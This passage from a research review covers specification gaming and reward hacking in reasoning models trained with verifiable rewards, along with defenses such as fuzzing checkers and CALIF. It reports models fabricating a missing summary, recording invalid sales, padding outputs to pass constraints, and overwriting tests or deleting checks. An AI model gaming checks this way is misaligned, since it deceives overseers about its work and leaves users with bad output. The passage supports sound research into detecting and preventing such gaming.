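If RLVR teaches models a general habit of trying to pass the check, they might game tasks unlike those they trained on. *Towards Understanding Specification Gaming in Reasoning Models* (Nishimura-Gasparian, McCarthy and Lindner, 2026) tests this in eight settings. In one, a sales assistant can reach its quota only by recording an invalid sale. In another, a model has to summarize several articles, but one file is empty and the grading program checks only the format. Claude Sonnet 3.7 read the grading program, then made up a summary of the missing article.

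Nishimura-Gasparian and colleagues tested leading models from 2025, and all of them gamed at least some of the time in most settings. Grok 4 did so most often and the Claude models least often. To isolate the effect of training, the researchers compared four pairs of open models before and after reinforcement learning for reasoning. In every pair, the trained model gamed 32 to 170 percent more often. The average increase was 301 percent in coding settings and 43 percent in the others, which fits the large amount of coding in the training data.

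Greater ability explains part of the increase. Before training, some models couldn't get far enough in the harder settings to game them. Their earlier good behavior may therefore have depended on incompetence, so the result isn't reassuring.

Longer reasoning had a weaker effect. All six models tested at two levels of effort gamed more at high effort than at low, but for three of them the error bars overlapped. Each model also had at least one setting where more reasoning reduced gaming. The two Claude models gamed at least as much with reasoning switched off as at any other level. So the sharp rise that Helff and colleagues found in GPT-5 mini probably does not hold for all models.

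Nishimura-Gasparian and colleagues also tried giving the models an acceptable way to give up. In the three settings with an impossible task, the instructions told them to skip it or enter a command to stop. An agent that waits for a certificate has a similar fallback when it can't find an action that passes. Letting the models give up greatly reduced gaming by the OpenAI and xAI models, but had little effect on the others or slightly increased their gaming. It worked best in the setting with the missing article, where every model except Grok 4 (7 percent) gamed less than 3 percent of the time.

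Telling models not to use the particular trick reduced gaming in every model except Claude Sonnet 3.7, which rarely gamed to begin with. The instruction nearly eliminated the invalid sales but had less effect in the coding settings. Designers usually don't know every trick in advance, so an instruction used in practice would have to be vaguer and might work less well.

### Why random errors can be harmless

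Studies seem to disagree about how much harm imperfect checkers do. In *An Imperfect Verifier is Good Enough*, Plesner, Guzmán and Athalye (2026) trained a model to write short programs and checked them with three unit tests per problem. For each problem, they reversed every test result for the model's whole group of programs with probability p. Average scores stayed within 1 point of normal training with p up to 20 percent, and within about 2 points at 30 percent. The confidence intervals allow larger losses, of up to about 3 points at 20 percent.

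Reversing all the results turns the lesson from a group upside down. A group therefore teaches the right lesson with probability 1 − p and the opposite with probability p, so that on average

strength of the lesson = (1 − 2p) × normal strength.

With 20 percent noise, the model still learns in the right direction at about 60 percent of the normal strength. *Rate or Fate?* (2026) draws a similar conclusion from the quantity

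J = (share of correct answers accepted) − (share of wrong answers accepted),

which is unrelated to the objective J above. A checker that accepts 90 percent of correct answers and 30 percent of wrong ones has a J of 0.6. Random errors mostly slow training down if J is positive, but at zero or below, more training stalls or makes the model worse.

Both results depend on errors that the model can't learn to trigger. Suppose a checker accepts every correct answer and one wrong answer in ten. If it accepts wrong answers at random, a wrong answer earns 0.1 on average and a correct one earns 1, so training still favors correctness. But if it accepts only the wrong answers that contain a certain word, those answers earn 1 every time, and the model can raise the error rate from 10 percent to 100 percent by using the word.

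In *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse*, Egashira, Vero and colleagues (2026) ran this experiment with long sums. When the checker accepted any answer containing "Certainly," the model began its answers with that word and otherwise mostly reasoned as before. Its accuracy improved but leveled off too early. When the word was "python," the model wrote Python-like code, made up the output and almost stopped getting sums right. Gupta and Joshi report final accuracies of 64.3 percent for "Certainly" and 0.6 percent for "python," compared with 85.6 percent for an accurate checker.

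Egashira and colleagues explain the difference by how common the answers that trigger an error are at first and whether those answers tend to be better or worse than average. If they are common and worse than average, rewarding them destroys the skill. If they are better than average, the model keeps much of the skill but loses the incentive to improve. Triggers that are rare and linked to bad answers tend to disappear.

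The initial error rate is therefore a poor predictor of the damage. Egashira and colleagues compared a checker that accepted near misses on both sides of the right answer with one that accepted them on only one side. The one-sided checker accepted fewer wrong answers but did more harm, perhaps because it taught the model to aim consistently too high or too low.

### When the same error works everywhere

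Zhang (2026), in *When the Reward Suite Is Leaky*, found that natural errors in test suites did almost no harm, even though they are systematic, in that a weak test accepts the same wrong program every time. Zhang trained small coding models on 250 problems, using either the original tests, about three per problem, or a separate set of about a hundred per problem. In the main model, training on the weaker original tests raised the training reward by 8.37 points. On new problems, the model trained on those tests scored only 0.20 points lower than the one trained on the larger set, and Zhang could rule out a gap of more than about 0.75 points.

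About half of the rewarded answers that failed the larger test set contained real mistakes, and the rest failed mainly because of faults in the tests. The share of such answers didn't grow during training, and the untrained models already made the same kinds of mistakes. This is what the quantilizer comparison predicts. The models had 1 to 1.5 billion parameters and were trained for 400 steps, so the result doesn't show what a more capable model would do with the same tests.

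Li and colleagues suggest that these findings may differ because of how many tasks accept the same wrong answer. They trained a tiny model on 64 multiplication problems with a checker that always accepted one wrong answer to each, and varied how many problems shared the same wrong answer. Before training, about 13 percent of the model's accepted answers were errors. Training reduced this share to 2.5 percent when each wrong answer passed on only one problem. When the same wrong answer passed on all 64, the share ended at 16 percent on average, with large differences between runs, and rose to more than 70 percent at a higher learning rate.

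The reason is that the model uses the same parameters for every problem. Each problem that accepts a wrong answer makes it more likely everywhere, and each problem that rejects it makes it less likely everywhere. In the simplest version of their theory, a wrong answer spreads if

(share of problems that accept it) > (the model's current pass rate).

A trick that works on 60 percent of problems would spread while the model passes 40 percent of the time and become rarer once the model passes 80 percent. A trick that works on 5 percent would become rarer in both cases. This is only a rough guide, because Li and colleagues found that other effects were about as large and that the outcome also depended on the learning rate. But when they gave each problem its own copy of the model, the number of problems that shared the error no longer mattered.

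A list of trains passes the check on every one of Helff and colleagues' tasks, while a wrong program that passes Zhang's tests usually does so on only one problem. That would explain why shortcuts spread in Helff's experiment but not in Zhang's. Li and colleagues present this as a hypothesis, since nobody has measured how widely the errors that pass the checks are shared across problems in those language-model experiments. The theory also doesn't fully explain why Zhang's errors stayed level instead of shrinking.

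In *Optimistic Verifiers Get Hacked*, Arunkumar, Gandhudi and colleagues (2026) used tasks whose answers a computer can score exactly. A model had to name the facts that explained why an access-control program had allowed or blocked a request. One flawed checker tested whether the named facts were enough to determine the decision but didn't penalize irrelevant ones. The model learned to name eight facts where three were enough. Its score from the checker reached 0.94, but its true score fell from 0.73 to 0.67. When the model was trained with an exact checker instead, its true score rose to 0.87.

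Another checker tested only whether the model made the right decision. The model passed almost immediately, so it learned nothing from 137 of the 150 training steps, and its explanations got slightly worse. This design came closest to producing a satisficer, because the model stopped changing once it passed, but it settled before learning the part of the task that the designers cared about.

Checker errors did no harm when better answers still ranked above worse ones. Gupta and Joshi similarly conclude from their survey that the damage depends less on how often a checker is wrong than on whether the model can find an error and trigger it again.

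### Testing the checker before training

A designer can look for repeatable errors before the model does. Ray (2026), in *Before the Model Learns the Bug*, feeds a checker many deliberately wrong answers, a method known as fuzzing, and compares its verdicts with those of a stricter version. One deliberately weak checker was supposed to confirm that a model had called a software tool correctly, but it looked only for the required fields. It accepted 87 percent of the wrong calls. Ray then added checks one at a time:

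| Check added | Wrong calls accepted |
|---|---|
| Required fields only | 87.4% |
| Correct tool name | 74.8% |
| Correct values in the fields | 37.4% |
| No extra fields | 24.8% |
| No duplicate fields | 12.4% |
| Nothing outside the call itself | 0% |

The zero applies only to the wrong calls that Ray generated. The checkers were toys with planted bugs, but they show how quickly a search can find such errors. In 98 of 100 trials, a program that Ray let choose answers at random from a fixed pool needed at most two tries to find a wrong answer that the weak checker accepted.

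Stricter checks can also reject good answers. In a comparison of two existing mathematics checkers, the stricter one accepted none of 60 answers that broke Ray's rules, while the other accepted 10. But the stricter one could read only 76 percent of all answers, compared with 90 percent for the other. Wrongly rejecting answers usually does less damage than wrongly accepting them. When Egashira and colleagues rejected every answer written in English, one of their models learned to answer in Chinese and eventually did well. However, Gupta and Joshi report lasting damage in another study, where a mathematics checker's ordinary mistakes lowered final accuracy from about 54.5 to 51.8 percent.

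Which errors a repair removes can matter as well as how many. Li and colleagues compared two repairs that removed the same number of accepted errors. One removed a wrong answer that passed on every problem, and the other removed wrong answers that each passed on only a few. After training, the first repair led to higher accuracy than the second, by 8 points at one learning rate and 38 at another.

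Zhang found that locating the errors a model is likely to make takes little compute. Before training, Zhang drew 16 programs per problem from the original model and recorded how often they passed the weak tests but failed the larger set. On the problems this audit flagged, 46 percent of the programs rewarded during training were errors of this kind, compared with 2 percent on the other problems. Arunkumar and colleagues instead measured how often a checker prefers the worse of two answers, and whether it tends to score answers too high or too low. Together with a short trial run, these measurements predicted the kind of failure but not the amount of damage.

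If an exact checker exists but is impractical to run at every training step, running it occasionally can still help. In Egashira and colleagues' experiments, using it at one in every ten steps was enough to prevent most early leveling off, but preventing the "python" collapse required using it at every other step. The model usually kept using the magic word, but it learned to combine it with correct reasoning.

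Another option is to limit how far training can move the answers. Tests of instruction following often check an added constraint but not whether the response answers the question. *Diagnosing and Correcting Reward Hacking in Verifiable Instruction Following* (Yoon, Seo and colleagues, 2026) gives an example in which DeepSeek V4 Pro had to include exactly five numbers in an explanation. It replied with little more than the numbers 0 to 4 and got full credit. AI judges rated that reply 2 out of 10, but when the model answered the same question without the constraint, they rated its answer above 9.

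Yoon and colleagues' remedy, CALIF, measures how likely the original model would be to give a response if it saw only the question. A response gets a bonus if it meets at least part of the constraint and this likelihood falls between two limits, which come from the original model's own answers with and without the constraint. A response above the upper limit gets no bonus, because pushing the likelihood higher tends to produce repetitive text. Moskovitz and colleagues' training toward a set point likewise stops rewarding increases in the measured quantity beyond a certain level.

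Across five small models, ordinary RLVR raised constraint scores from 27 to 45 out of 100 but lowered response quality from 4.5 to 3.0 out of 10. CALIF raised constraint scores less than half as much, to 35, but kept quality at about 4.6, avoiding a loss that the checker couldn't detect.

None of these remedies has been tested much. Gupta and Joshi found only seven studies that tested a defense against repeatable errors during training, each with one task or a few models.

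### Coding models in use

Developers and outside evaluators have seen similar behavior in models that people use. In June 2025, METR, which tests AI systems, published the report *Recent frontier models are reward hacking*. According to Nishimura-Gasparian and colleagues, it describes incidents in realistic software tasks and deals mainly with OpenAI's o3. Helff and colleagues cite it among several reports of models that overwrote tests, replaced scoring functions, deleted checks or ended a program early to get a passing score.

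According to Nishimura-Gasparian and colleagues, Anthropic reported in February 2025 that its Claude 3.7 Sonnet model sometimes wrote code to fit particular test cases instead of solving the general problem. The company attributed this at least partly to reinforcement learning that had rewarded the same behavior. In a later report, Anthropic measured how often Claude 3.7 and Claude 4 models exploited realistic coding tasks, but it didn't release the tasks, so outsiders can't easily repeat the measurements.

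Gupta and Joshi cite a study of 13 leading models on tasks where an agent uses software tools and a script grades the result. The models exploited the grading script in 0 to 22.3 percent of cases, depending on the model. Hardening the scripts cut exploits from 6.5 to 0.8 percent without reducing the number of tasks the models completed. The study tested finished models, which had no chance to learn the hardened scripts' weaknesses. As of September 2026, Gupta and Joshi had found no study that trained agents against checks on long tasks of this kind.
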